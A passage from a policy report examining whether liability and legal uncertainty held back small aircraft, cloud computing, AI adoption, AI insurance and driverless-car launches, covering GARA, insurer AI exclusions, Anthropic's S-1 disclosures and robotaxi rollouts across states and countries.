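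Small planes last for decades, and before 1994 manufacturers faced no federal time limit on suits over them. Rodriguez (2005), in *Tort Reform & GARA*, reports that Cessna defended at least one suit over a plane that was 47 years old. Another manufacturer, Beech, studied 203 crashes over four years. Federal investigators had attributed none of them to a design or manufacturing defect, yet Beech spent an average of $530,000 defending each claim. Cessna stopped making piston-engine planes in 1986, and its chairman later called unlimited exposure to lawsuits the "sole reason". Piper filed for bankruptcy in 1991. The National Academies' *Product Liability and Innovation* (1994) also names liability costs as a major reason production nearly ended.

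Congress responded with the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which passed the Senate by 91 votes to 8 and became law in August 1994. It ends the manufacturer's liability for accidents that happen more than 18 years after a plane's first delivery, if the plane has fewer than 20 seats and isn't flying a scheduled passenger service. A new part starts its own 18-year clock. There are four exceptions:

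- The manufacturer misled the Federal Aviation Administration or withheld safety information from it.
- The injured person was on board for emergency medical treatment.
- The injured person was not on the aircraft.
- The manufacturer had given a written warranty lasting longer than 18 years.

The second and third exceptions protect people who, unlike pilots, had not agreed to the bargain. The main pilots' association told Congress that 92% of pilots supported the Act.

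Shipments tripled to 2,816 by 2000. Cessna reopened its piston-engine lines in 1996. One large manufacturer told GAO that its open lawsuits had fallen from about 900 in the early 1980s to about 80. Alexander Tabarrok, an economist who has studied the Act, writes in *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013) that it revitalized the industry.

Whether liability caused the collapse is much less certain. Tarry and Truitt (1995), in *Rhetoric and Reality*, accept that lawsuits hurt manufacturers but argue nobody had established how much. They also object to treating aviation as a test case for wider reform, because a revival after the Act would look like proof that the reform had worked, whatever its cause.

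Experts consulted by GAO rated the price of a new aircraft as the biggest factor in the decline. That price included liability costs, among others. Other factors included recessions, the repeal of a tax credit for business investment, rising fuel and maintenance costs, and competition from other hobbies. The thousands of planes sold in the 1970s were still flying, and a buyer could get one for much less than a new model.

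Some demand moved to kit planes, which owners largely build themselves. From 1989 to 1992, more new single-engine registrations were for amateur-built planes than for factory-built ones. GAO attributes their appeal to lower cost. Part of the collapse may have been a shift from factory-built planes to kits rather than a loss of flying.

The three big manufacturers said that liability cost them $70,000 to $100,000 for every plane they built. That number partly reflects falling sales, because they were spreading the cost of lawsuits about old planes across fewer and fewer new ones. If the Act had removed most of this cost, prices should have dropped. But the average price of a piston-engine plane rose from $162,000 in 1994 to $220,000 in 1999, or 25% after inflation. Industry representatives said that buyers were getting more advanced aircraft.

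Lawsuits over old planes are also a weak reason to stop building new ones, because a manufacturer that stops avoids liability only for the planes it doesn't build. Cessna stopped in 1986 and still paid almost $25 million a year to defend lawsuits. The Act reduced the liability for a new plane only after its eighteenth year, and at a 10% discount rate, a dollar owed in 18 years costs 18 cents today. Old lawsuits could still hold back production by using up cash or scaring off insurers, but the Act's saving on each new plane was much smaller than the industry's figures imply.

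The recovery also lacks a good comparison group. Experts consulted by GAO ranked the Act first among the causes of the rise in manufacturing, but they also credited the strong economy and fractional ownership, in which several companies share a business jet. Even in 2000, manufacturers shipped only 16% as many aircraft as in 1978. The Act probably helped some production return, but it's hard to say more with confidence.

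### What pilots did when they could no longer sue

The Act's effect on accidents is easier to measure than its effect on sales. Normally, when liability moves from the manufacturer to the user, both change their behaviour, and the accident rate reflects both changes. But the manufacturers had designed and sold these planes many years earlier, so any sudden change at the 18-year mark had to come mainly from the people who owned and flew them.

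Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used registration and accident records from 1982 to 2003 for a sample of 20,000 planes. They compared planes over and under 18 years old, before and after the Act, controlling for model, year of manufacture and the ordinary effects of age. When the right to sue ended, the probability of an accident fell by about 11%. At 1993 accident levels, that would mean roughly 150 fewer accidents and 58 fewer deaths. In the version published in 2012, they estimated a fall of about 13.6%, according to Marginal Revolution.

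They tested the result in several ways. They found a fall of almost the same size when they looked only at planes that reached 18 after the Act had passed. When they pretended that the Act had passed in 1987, the effect vanished. A narrower comparison of planes aged 17 and 19 gave a drop of about 15%, but it was too imprecise to be statistically significant. The estimate also depends on how the model treats ageing. It is 19% if the model assumes a straight-line relationship between age and accidents, and about 11% in more flexible versions.

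Part of the improvement came from less flying. Owners kept about 5% fewer planes in active use after the right to sue ended, and night flying, which is more dangerous, fell by about two-thirds from a low base. The evidence on total hours flown is weak.

Pilots also seem to have become more careful. Information on seat belts and flight plans came only from accident reports, and careful pilots appear in those less often because they crash less. Helland and Tabarrok therefore looked separately at accidents that investigators blamed entirely on the weather, where pilots' habits should have made little difference to who crashed. They concluded that pilots without the right to sue were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans.

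These results fit the models in which a user who bears more of the loss takes more care. That effect depends on the user having control over the risk, and general aviation pilots have a lot of control, since GAO attributes more than two-thirds of accidents to pilot error. Safety improved, but people hurt in older planes generally lost the chance of compensation from the manufacturer, even when a defect had caused the crash.

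### A copyright ruling and investment in cloud computing

The aviation and implant Acts took liability away, while a case about television recording comes closer to removing doubt about the law. Cablevision, an American cable company, planned a video recorder that would store each customer's programmes on the company's own servers instead of a box at home. Television and film companies sued for copyright infringement and won in the trial court in 2007. In August 2008, a federal appeals court in New York reversed the decision, holding that the customer who pressed the button made the copy, not Cablevision. Other companies that stored customers' files on remote servers, the basic service in cloud computing, had faced the same question.

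Josh Lerner, an economist at Harvard Business School, compared venture capital investment in American and European cloud companies before and after the ruling. In *The Impact of Copyright Policy Changes on Venture Capital Investment in Cloud Computing Companies* (2011), he estimated that the ruling brought American companies an extra $728 million to $1.3 billion over about two and a half years. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade association with an interest in the answer, supported the study.

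Cloud computing was growing quickly in those years and the financial crisis was under way, so American and European investment might have diverged without the ruling. Some of the money could also have come from other American start-ups or from Europe, in which case the ruling shifted more investment than it created. Venture funding also comes well before deployment, and the legal risk concerned copyright, not injury.

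The ruling also favoured the companies, so investors may have been waiting for a clear answer or may simply have liked the outcome.

### What carries over to driverless cars, drones and AI software

The other cases have the same problem. In each, the amount firms expected to pay and the uncertainty about that amount rose or fell together.

| Event | Expected liability or legal cost | Legal doubt | What followed |
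|---|---|---|---|
| Suits against implant suppliers from 1990 | Up | Up | Implant patents fell 36% relative to other devices |
| Biomaterials Act, 1998 | Down | Down | Implant patents caught up within four or five years |
| Mass lawsuits over devices | Up during the suits | Up during the suits | Defendants' launches fell about 40%, then recovered |
| Aviation Act, 1994 | Down for old aircraft | Down for old aircraft | Shipments tripled by 2000; accidents fell 11% to 14% |
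| Cablevision ruling, 2008 | Down | Down | Venture investment rose relative to Europe |

These events give fairly good evidence that a large increase in legal exposure can reduce launches, but very little evidence about the effect of legal uncertainty alone. None of them is a moderate legal defeat, which could separate the two effects.

These studies also provide little direct evidence about newer technologies. The earlier work that Galasso and Luo reviewed in 2024 covered manufacturers' insurance costs, doctors' liability and implant suppliers, but none of it measured launches of driverless cars, drones or AI software. A comparable study would need a date on which a state changed who pays for a crash, similar states that made no change, and enough launches in both groups to compare.

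The supplier problem is the finding most likely to apply to AI. Galasso and Luo expect it when a large company sells a general-purpose input to many industries, many of its customers are small enough to go bankrupt after an accident, and the harm is too unpredictable for a complete contract. They mention AI and robotics as natural settings. A chip or battery maker that earns a tiny share of its revenue from drone start-ups could stop supplying them, as DuPont did with implant makers. A company that earns most of its money from risky customers can't leave so easily, and would be more likely to raise prices or refuse particular uses.

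The case for ending liability after a fixed period carries over less well to AI. Congress passed the aviation Act partly because federal regulators approve each aircraft design and require yearly inspections, so a defect was unlikely to stay hidden for 18 years. The *Riegel* protection similarly depends on the FDA having reviewed the device. Galasso and Luo contrast this federal oversight with driverless cars, which they describe as governed by varied and often unclear state rules.

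Whether others would respond as the pilots did depends on who controls the risk. Bearing more of the loss might make a Level 2 driver more careful, but a passenger in a Level 4 car could prevent crashes only by taking fewer trips. A carmaker can also rewrite its software overnight, whereas Cessna could do little about the design of a plane it had sold in 1970. If each software update counted as a new part, as replacement parts do under the aviation Act, it would restart the 18-year period.

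## What companies, doctors and insurers say about liability

There are no comparable studies of driverless cars, drones or AI software, so the claim that unsettled liability held these technologies back rests mostly on what lawyers, companies and insurers say. Some of their forecasts are old enough to compare with what happened.

### Forecasts about driverless cars

Researchers at RAND, an American policy research institute, considered drivers and manufacturers separately in their 2009 and 2014 reports on driverless cars. The 2014 report, *Autonomous Vehicle Technology*, found no unusual liability problem for drivers. Cars that crash less cost less to insure, so drivers and insurers would have good reason to want them. Manufacturers might face more product liability, and the researchers warned that this could delay cars that would benefit society overall.

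A manufacturer's liability costs can rise even as crashes fall, because drivers' insurers currently pay for most crashes. Suppose ordinary cars cause $100 million of claims a year, of which insurers pay $95 million and manufacturers $5 million. If driverless cars cut the total by 90% but the manufacturer pays all the remaining claims, its costs double to $10 million. Society saves $90 million, but the manufacturer benefits only if it can charge for those savings.

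RAND suggested that manufacturers could reduce their risk by selling the use of a car as a service, or by monitoring drivers more closely. Companies later did both. A company that sells rides can also include the cost of crashes in the fare, which passengers can afford because they no longer pay for car insurance. But liability may not have caused the move to ride services, because companies also have reason to keep ownership of cars that carry expensive sensors and work only in certain areas. RAND listed several ways Congress could help, including overriding state injury law and backing up private insurers, but saw serious drawbacks in each and doubted that any limit on liability was necessary.

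John Villasenor was more confident, arguing in a 2014 paper for Brookings, a Washington think tank, that existing law could deal with driverless cars without delaying them. He pointed to electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid. Courts had coped with it, and the federal road safety agency estimated that it saved more than 2,200 lives from 2008 to 2010. Villasenor thought courts had been adapting product liability law to new technology for half a century and would do so again. He wanted only narrow new laws, such as one protecting a carmaker from liability when another company's add-on system fails.

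The Key Largo case partly supports him, since the court used existing tests of a defective design. He had foreseen a similar dispute over how much warning a car must give before a human takes back control. But the verdict came more than six years after the crash, and Tesla appealed. Stability control was also an easy comparison, because a human still drives the car.

Marchant and Bazzi made the most pessimistic forecast in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability* (2020), calling manufacturers' fear of liability "one of the greatest roadblocks" to faster deployment. They thought the fear was justified because a driverless car can see in the dark and brake faster than a person, so after almost any crash a lawyer can argue that it should have avoided the collision, even if someone else caused it.

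In December 2017, a motorcyclist in San Francisco ran into a self-driving Chevrolet Bolt that had started to change lanes and then turned back. The police blamed only the motorcyclist, but he sued General Motors, which settled on terms his lawyer called satisfactory. Marchant and Bazzi doubted that a lawyer would have taken the case if a human had been driving the Bolt.

Marchant and Bazzi also expected juries to be harsh. People fear some risks more than the statistics justify, and a crash looks easier to prevent in hindsight. Juries may also punish companies that weigh safety against cost, exaggerate how safe a product is or hide information. A manufacturer could defend itself by pointing to its compliance with safety standards. They concluded that without some government intervention, injury law would make roads more dangerous.

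The forecast about juries has held up so far, though on very little evidence. The Key Largo jury awarded $200 million in punitive damages against a company accused of letting drivers expect too much of its system. However, that car was Level 2, and its driver was mostly to blame.

The forecast about deployment was less accurate. Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent, was already selling rides near Phoenix when the article appeared, usually with a human in the driver's seat. Later in 2020 it opened rides with no human driver to the public, before any jury had decided how to treat a fully driverless car. Worry about liability didn't stop this launch, though manufacturers may have been right to worry.

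### Surveys of firms and doctors

In early 2020, the polling company Ipsos asked 9,640 European businesses about obstacles to using AI, in a survey for the European Commission. The most common were difficulty hiring people with the right skills (57%) and the cost of adopting AI (52%), while 33% cited liability for potential damage.

When the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make it easier for victims to sue, it cited a different result from the same survey. Among firms that planned to use AI but hadn't started, 43% named liability, more than any other external obstacle. External obstacles don't include skills and cost. Both figures are accurate, but the second makes liability look much more important.

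The Commission dropped the proposal in 2025. The EU did pass a new product liability directive that counts software as a product, but it covers only products put on the market from December 9, 2026. The share of EU firms with at least ten employees that used AI rose from 8% in 2023 to 20% in 2025, according to Eurostat, the EU's statistics office. Unsettled liability didn't prevent that growth, though adoption might have been faster without it.

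Doctors have more at stake personally, because a patient can sue them for relying on a bad AI recommendation. In a late 2024 American Medical Association survey of 1,183 physicians, two-thirds said they used AI, up from 38% a year earlier. The growth was mostly in paperwork. Use for billing codes, charts and visit notes rose from 13% to 21%, while use for help with diagnosis rose only from 11% to 12%.

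Fear of lawsuits could explain that pattern by pushing doctors towards safer uses, since a badly written visit note rarely injures anyone. But paperwork is also what doctors most want to hand over, and diagnostic tools are harder to build and often need FDA clearance. When the association asked which regulatory step would do most to increase their trust in AI, 47% of the doctors chose more oversight. That might protect them in court, but it would also make the tools better.

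Surveys like these can't show which obstacle delayed a product, because a manager who ticks "liability" on a list may also have been waiting for a working product and a budget.

Companies also have reasons to exaggerate. Telling a legislature that liability is the problem may win them protection from lawsuits, which Tesla's supporters hope to win on appeal. Blaming the law is less embarrassing than admitting that a system can't handle rain or roadworks, and it doesn't scare customers. Audi pointed to the law when it dropped its Level 3 system in 2020, but that explanation alone isn't enough to show whether the system was ready.

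### Insurers write AI out of standard policies

Insurers' opinions deserve more weight because they lose money when they are wrong. In late 2025, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked American regulators to let them exclude AI risks from business policies, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. WR Berkley's wording would exclude any claim resulting from any use of AI. AIG told Illinois regulators that it expected claims over generative AI to increase.

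Many American insurers take their policy wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a company that drafts standard forms. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes growing interest in three ISO exclusions. The exclusions attach to commercial general liability policies, which pay when a business injures someone or damages their property. The broadest removes cover for any injury or damage arising from generative AI. A narrower one removes cover only for claims such as defamation, and the third applies to policies that cover products.

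These exclusions began to take effect in January 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers also sought permission to exclude AI, and state regulators approved more than 80% of the requests. More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS.

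It's hard to tell how many businesses have lost cover. In *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, Rosanes (August 2026) counted 2,369 generative AI exclusion records in force. He also reported that no admitted insurer, meaning one licensed by the state and using approved terms, sold replacement cover. The United States has millions of businesses, so the exclusions may affect only a small share of them. CSIS thinks most existing policies still cover AI because insurers wrote them before generative AI spread.

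Other policies don't mention AI. This is still the most common situation, and it may lead to disputes over claims, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026). A business can therefore be unsure whether a court will hold it liable and whether its insurer will pay. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty", according to *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026). EconoFact adds that an exclusion is hard to apply when nobody can prove that AI was involved.

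To price a policy, an insurer needs to know roughly how often losses happen and how large they get. Losses also need to happen at different times, so that premiums from customers who have no losses cover those who do. According to CSIS, the Geneva Association, an insurance industry research group, found that generative AI fails three of nine standard tests of insurability. The largest possible loss is too big, the frequency of losses is unknown, and insurers can't see which models their customers run or how carefully they use them. One faulty model could also cause thousands of claims on the same day.

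Unsettled law makes this worse, but even if courts answered every open question about AI liability, an insurer still wouldn't know how often a given model fails or how many customers a failure would hurt at once.

An exclusion is also limited evidence that insurers fear a risk. They can easily request permission to use one, and they don't have to use it. Excluding a risk from standard policies also lets them sell separate cover for it. According to CSIS, insurers did this with cyberattacks, excluding some in the late 1990s and building a separate market in the 2010s.

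### Waymo's claims

Insurers have claims data for some driverless cars. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (2024), a study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re (a company that insures other insurers), covered 25.3 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human at the wheel. It compared claims against Waymo with about 500,000 claims against human drivers over 200 billion miles, adjusting for where the cars drove.

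| Claims over 25.3 million miles | Waymo | Expected for human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | 78 | 88% |
| Injury | 2 | 26 | 92% |

Two injury claims is a small number, and good luck could have lowered it. But even if Waymo's true average over that distance were about seven, near the top of the margin of error, it would still be roughly a quarter of the figure for human drivers. Waymo had an interest in the result and its staff helped write the study, though Swiss Re has its own reasons to get claims right.

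The figures help test Marchant and Bazzi's fear that liability could rise even as crashes fell. For Waymo's claims to cost as much per mile as human drivers' claims, its average property claim would have to be almost nine times as expensive and its average injury claim 13 times as expensive. Waymo might still pay more than carmakers do now, as in the $100 million example, because it also takes on what drivers' insurers used to pay.

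An insurer can learn a lot about ordinary crashes from Waymo's claims record, but much less about the cost of a rare crash that ends in an enormous verdict. One award the size of the $243 million Key Largo verdict, spread over Waymo's 25.3 million miles, would come to about $9.60 a mile.

### Specialist cover for AI

A few insurers do cover AI. CSIS reports that CFC added explicit AI cover to seven kinds of policy in June 2026, and Munich Re insures the performance of an AI tool for screening mortgages. Several smaller companies specialise in AI insurance, including Armilla AI and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company.

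Munich Re evaluated the mortgage tool before insuring it. Underwriters at Beazley, another insurer, ask customers how they control their AI before agreeing to cover them. In Shavell's analysis, insurance makes a firm more careful only if the insurer can check its precautions and adjust the price. These small products are closer to meeting that condition than a general policy that never mentions AI.

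However, their limits are low. CSIS puts the most that one customer can buy at $25 million to $50 million, far below the largest awards and settlements.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Most specialist AI cover for one customer | $25–50 million |
| Key Largo verdict against Tesla | $243 million |
| OpenAI's reported maximum cover | About $300 million |
| Anthropic's copyright settlement | $1.5 billion |

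Anthropic's insurance didn't pay for all of its copyright settlement, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. The settlement wasn't over injury, but it shows that an AI company's legal costs can exceed what insurers will cover.

### Missing cover rarely stops a launch

CSIS argues that many American businesses are "effectively prohibited" from activities they can't insure. Its best examples come from shipping. In 2012, the United States and its European allies used sanctions to cut off insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil, and exports collapsed. In March 2026, insurers withdrew war cover for the Strait of Hormuz, and shipowners judged the route too risky to use.

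Nearly all major oil terminals turn away tankers that lack this insurance. Most AI products face no such rule, so a company can put a chatbot on its website without showing anyone an insurance policy. The comparison with shipping fits AI better where the law or a customer requires proof of insurance. California, for example, requires companies testing driverless cars to show they can pay $5 million in damages, though it accepts a bond or the company's own funds in place of insurance.

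An AI exclusion can affect a small business's decisions only if the owner knows about it. Suppose a contractor with $400,000 in assets uses an AI tool that has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 million in damage. If the contractor's policy covers the tool, the insurer pays the victim in full. If the policy excludes AI, the contractor can lose only the $400,000, so the expected cost is $4,000 a year. If the tool saves $10,000 a year, the contractor keeps using it, and if the damage occurs, the victim bears the remaining $600,000.

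A contractor who hasn't read the exclusion has even less reason to stop using the tool, since it still seems to be covered. Such contractors may be common. Lucas (2026) writes in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that exclusions are spreading and most clients haven't checked their cover.

Large companies have knowingly deployed AI without full insurance cover. Tesla has told investors in its annual reports that it generally self-insures against product liability claims over its vehicles, so it pays any awards itself. OpenAI and Anthropic kept selling their models with insurance cover far smaller than the claims they faced. Companies that shelved an AI product because they couldn't get insurance are much harder to find, though a small firm that gave up quietly would leave little trace.

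Cyber insurance is a useful precedent for AI. CSIS says the market took about 20 years to mature, but businesses connected their computers to the internet without waiting for it. Many carried the risk themselves, and the damage fell on them and on the people whose data they lost. If insurers exclude AI from their policies, companies could likewise deploy it and carry the risk themselves, although CSIS expects them to hold back on AI if exclusions become normal at the next round of renewals.

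### Risks that companies disclose to investors

Companies selling shares in the United States must list the main risks to their business. They have good reason to list nearly everything, because investors find it harder to sue a company over a danger it has disclosed. Listing a risk therefore doesn't show that the company changed its plans.

Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26, the first public step towards selling its shares on the stock market. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing's 69,800-word risk section describes dangers to investors but barely covers dangers to everyone else. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that one of the listed risks is that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic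 or existential risks to humanity". The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the relevant parts closely and thought that Anthropic still played down the danger considerably.

Anthropic said that its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for the harm from a serious AI incident, according to Zeballos-Roig (2026), in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. The insurance industry as a whole might also lack the capacity or expertise to cover such harm, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). That is a problem for proposals to make frontier developers buy insurance.

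Anthropic gave a different reason for holding back a model. It told investors that it might delay, restrict or cancel a release if evaluations or monitoring showed that more testing was needed, and that doing so could cost it customers and help its competitors. It listed liability among the consequences of a severe incident. Nothing in that explanation suggests that Anthropic was waiting for courts to settle the law, although a cautious company may test more partly because it fears lawsuits.

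CSIS says that AI companies cap their own liability in contracts, which leaves the rest with the businesses that use their models, and then with consumers. But according to Sellers, the filing shows that Anthropic has also given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's legal losses with no upper limit. Large customers may have enough bargaining power to push some of the risk back to the developer.

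Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand by Mowshowitz's count, enough to pay the Key Largo verdict more than 500 times. But it had also committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing, so much of the cash may be gone before a large claim arrives. Anthropic is far from judgment-proof for ordinary injuries, but neither its cash nor its insurance would be enough to cover the kind of catastrophe it described to investors.

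## Where driverless cars were tested and launched

If doubt about who pays for crashes decided where companies launched driverless cars, the cars should have appeared first in places that had settled the question, or where injured people find it hard to win in court. Companies could choose among 50 American states and several countries that wanted them. Their choices are unusually well documented because taxi services operate in public.

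### Uber's week in San Francisco

In mid-December 2016, Uber put self-driving Volvos on the streets of San Francisco, with employees in the front seats to take over if needed. California required a permit to test such cars, and 20 other companies were testing under one, but Uber refused to apply. It argued that the rule didn't cover its cars because they couldn't drive themselves continuously, although it promoted them as self-driving (Galvan, *Uber moves self-driving cars from California to Arizona*, 2016). Uber compared them to Teslas with Autopilot, which needed no permit, according to CNNMoney's *Uber to test self-driving cars in Arizona after California roadblock*.

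After a week of negotiation, California's motor vehicle department announced that it would revoke the registrations of all 16 cars. It invited Uber to apply for the permit, but Uber declined. The next day, December 22, the cars left for Arizona by truck. Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, who had been trying to attract Uber on social media, said that "California may not want you, but we do". An Arizona transport official told CNNMoney that the state had no special rules for self-driving cars, which needed only the same registration as any other vehicle.

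Arizona's injury law was slightly more favorable to Uber than California's. In Arizona, each party at fault generally pays only its own share, while in California a company that is partly at fault can owe all of the victim's medical bills and lost earnings. California's version of the risk-utility test also requires the manufacturer to prove that its design was worth the risk, whereas in Arizona the injured person must prove the design was defective. However, Arizona's constitution forbids the legislature from limiting damages for death or injury. Neither state had decided who would pay when software was driving.

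California's injury law did not change during Uber's week in San Francisco. Uber could have studied that law before it started there, and it left only when the state enforced the permit rule. Who counted as the driver also mattered less than usual, because an employer generally has to pay for its employees' careless driving. In March 2017, Uber got the permit it had refused to apply for and returned to San Francisco with two cars, under the same injury law.

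This was a shift in location, but it was caused by a permit rule rather than unsettled liability. Permit holders had to report their crashes and, once a year, how often a human had taken over from the software. Arizona required neither report.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, one of Uber's self-driving Volvos hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and then as a bicycle, and lost track of her path each time the label changed. Uber hadn't designed the software to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while its software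 was driving. The only person in the car, an Uber employee named Rafaela Vasquez, had been streaming a television show on a phone.

Uber halted its road tests immediately after the crash, and eight days later Ducey suspended the company's testing in Arizona. Three days after the suspension, news broke that Uber had settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter for an undisclosed amount. In March 2019, a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez, Uber's employee, in 2020. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of probation.

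Unsettled law did not delay Uber's payment. Uber had little to gain from arguing about its software because its employee at the wheel had been inattentive. Because the case settled, no court ruled on the software. Uber closed its Arizona testing operation that May, resumed testing on a small scale in Pittsburgh in December, and sold the self-driving business two years later.

The NTSB criticised Arizona for its lack of oversight. But a crash like the one that killed Herzberg might still have happened if Uber had stayed in California and taken the test permit. The permit didn't require the state to inspect the software, so California might well have missed the same flaws.

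### Britain, Germany and Michigan

Parliament settled part of the liability question for Britain in July 2018 with the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The insurer can refuse or reduce payment to an owner who altered the software or failed to install a safety-critical update.

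German law had largely settled who was liable before driverless cars arrived. Since 1909, a vehicle's keeper, usually the owner, has been liable for injuries caused by running it, even if nobody drove carelessly. In 2017, the German parliament permitted cars that drive themselves while a human stands by to take over. It also doubled the maximum the keeper would owe for deaths and injuries in a crash caused by the automation, from €5 million to €10 million. A second law in 2021 allowed cars with no driver at all in approved areas, under the supervision of a human who could intervene remotely. It also required the keeper to carry insurance covering that supervisor's liability.

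Waymo opened rides with no human driver to the public near Phoenix in October 2020, when Arizona had no comparable rule about who would pay. By 2026 it had about 4,000 cars in the United States. Britain and Germany were still among the ten countries it planned to enter, as were Japan, Spain and Canada, according to *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026). Baidu, the Chinese technology company, had several hundred driverless taxis in Wuhan by 2024, when China also had no national rule on liability for them.

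Clear law was therefore not necessary for a launch. Whether it helps is harder to say, because the countries differ in other ways.

Britain's rule came into force only in April 2021, and it applied only to models that the government had listed as able to drive themselves. The list was empty for years. Britain had no general system for authorising driverless cars until the Automated Vehicles Act of 2024, and the government didn't plan to have that system fully running until the second half of 2027, although it intended to allow pilot services earlier. In Germany, no company could run a car without a driver until the 2021 law. The lack of legal permission is enough to explain why neither country had early driverless services.

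The British rule also gave victims more certainty than manufacturers. A victim knows which insurer to claim from, but the insurer's claim against the manufacturer depends on ordinary product liability and negligence law, and it is uncertain how that law applies to software. A company deciding whether to launch would still have had to guess how much it might owe.

The companies' origins also matter. Google started its project in California, and American engineers are likely to test near home. Waymo had Alphabet's money and borrowed another $5 billion in autumn 2026. Weather is another reason to choose the American Sun Belt. Of the 14 places where Waymo had fleets in September 2026, only Denver reliably gets heavy snow.

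Michigan makes a fairer comparison with Arizona, since both states are under the same federal vehicle standards. In December 2016, the same month that Uber's cars left San Francisco, Michigan passed a law allowing carmakers to run driverless taxi networks if they accepted liability when the automated system was at fault. The law assigned liability more clearly than any rule in Arizona or California, and Michigan has the most carmakers of any state. Yet none of those 14 Waymo cities was in Michigan. Michigan's winters are a good reason for that, and the law at first favoured established carmakers over technology companies, so the comparison can't rule out a small benefit from clear law, though a large one should have been visible.

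The American launches are less surprising given who owns the robotaxis. When a privately owned car crashes, the owner, the manufacturer and the software supplier may all blame each other. But Waymo writes the software, owns the cars and sells the rides. It therefore pays most of the damages whether a court treats the crash as careless driving or a defective product, and only the legal test and the amount are uncertain.

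### Four American services

Waymo wasn't alone in starting while the law was unsettled.

| Service (owner) | First rides for the public without a driver | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo (Alphabet) | Phoenix area, October 2020 | About 4,000 cars in October 2026 |
| Cruise (General Motors) | San Francisco, early 2022 | About 950 cars recalled in November 2023; closed |
| Tesla | Austin, June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat | About ten cars at the start |
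| Zoox (Amazon) | Las Vegas, September 2025 | About 50 vehicles in late 2025 |

Cruise stopped driverless operations in every city because California suspended its permits to run without drivers. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which ran her over, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. California's motor vehicle department suspended the permits on October 24, partly because, it said, Cruise had withheld information about the dragging. Cruise later admitted giving federal investigators a false report.

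The injured woman settled with Cruise for a reported $8 million to $12 million, about a thousandth of the more than $10 billion that General Motors had put into the company. Losing permission to operate was a far larger threat to Cruise than the settlement. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding the taxi service, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

Permit rules affected both where and how Tesla launched its ride service. In Austin, Texas, which required no special driverless permit at the time, Tesla carried its first passengers in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat. In January 2026, it began giving some rides there with no employee in the car. In the San Francisco Bay Area, where Tesla had no permit for driverless rides, it started a similar service in July 2025 with employees behind the wheel. Tesla's liability for a crash was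 unsettled in both states, but the permit rules differed.

Zoox's vehicle has no steering wheel or pedals. Federal vehicle standards are written for cars with these controls, so Zoox needed an exemption before it could charge for rides, and its early passengers in Las Vegas and San Francisco rode free. Here too, the need for a regulator's permission limited the service, and that requirement had nothing to do with who would pay for a crash.

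Waymo kept expanding, opening in Denver, San Diego and Tampa on September 1, 2026, after tens of thousands of people had signed up (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026). Reports that autumn put its total at 13, 14 or 15 metro areas, partly because some counted San José separately from San Francisco. Waymo planned to have 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, 2026).

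Waymo doesn't publish the size of each local fleet, but Bloomberg has put together estimates, which Herger (2026) reproduces in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*. They add up to at least 3,800 cars. By state, the minimum figures are roughly these:

| State | Cars |
|---|---|
| California | 2,100, plus dozens in San Diego |
| Arizona | 500 |
| Texas | 450, plus dozens in San Antonio |
| Florida | 250, plus dozens in Tampa |
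| Georgia | 200 |
| Tennessee | 100 |
| Colorado | Dozens |

More than half of the cars are in California, which forced Uber to stop testing there in 2016 and has some of the country's strictest permit rules. It also has the largest and richest cities on the list. Its injury law is at least as generous to victims as Arizona's, yet Waymo has made the state the centre of its business.

### How quickly anyone acted on a known fault

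Supporters of liability argue that the threat of a lawsuit makes companies fix dangerous products. Waymo's problems in 2025 and 2026 allow a comparison between that threat and regulators' actions, because the faults were known and their dates were recorded.

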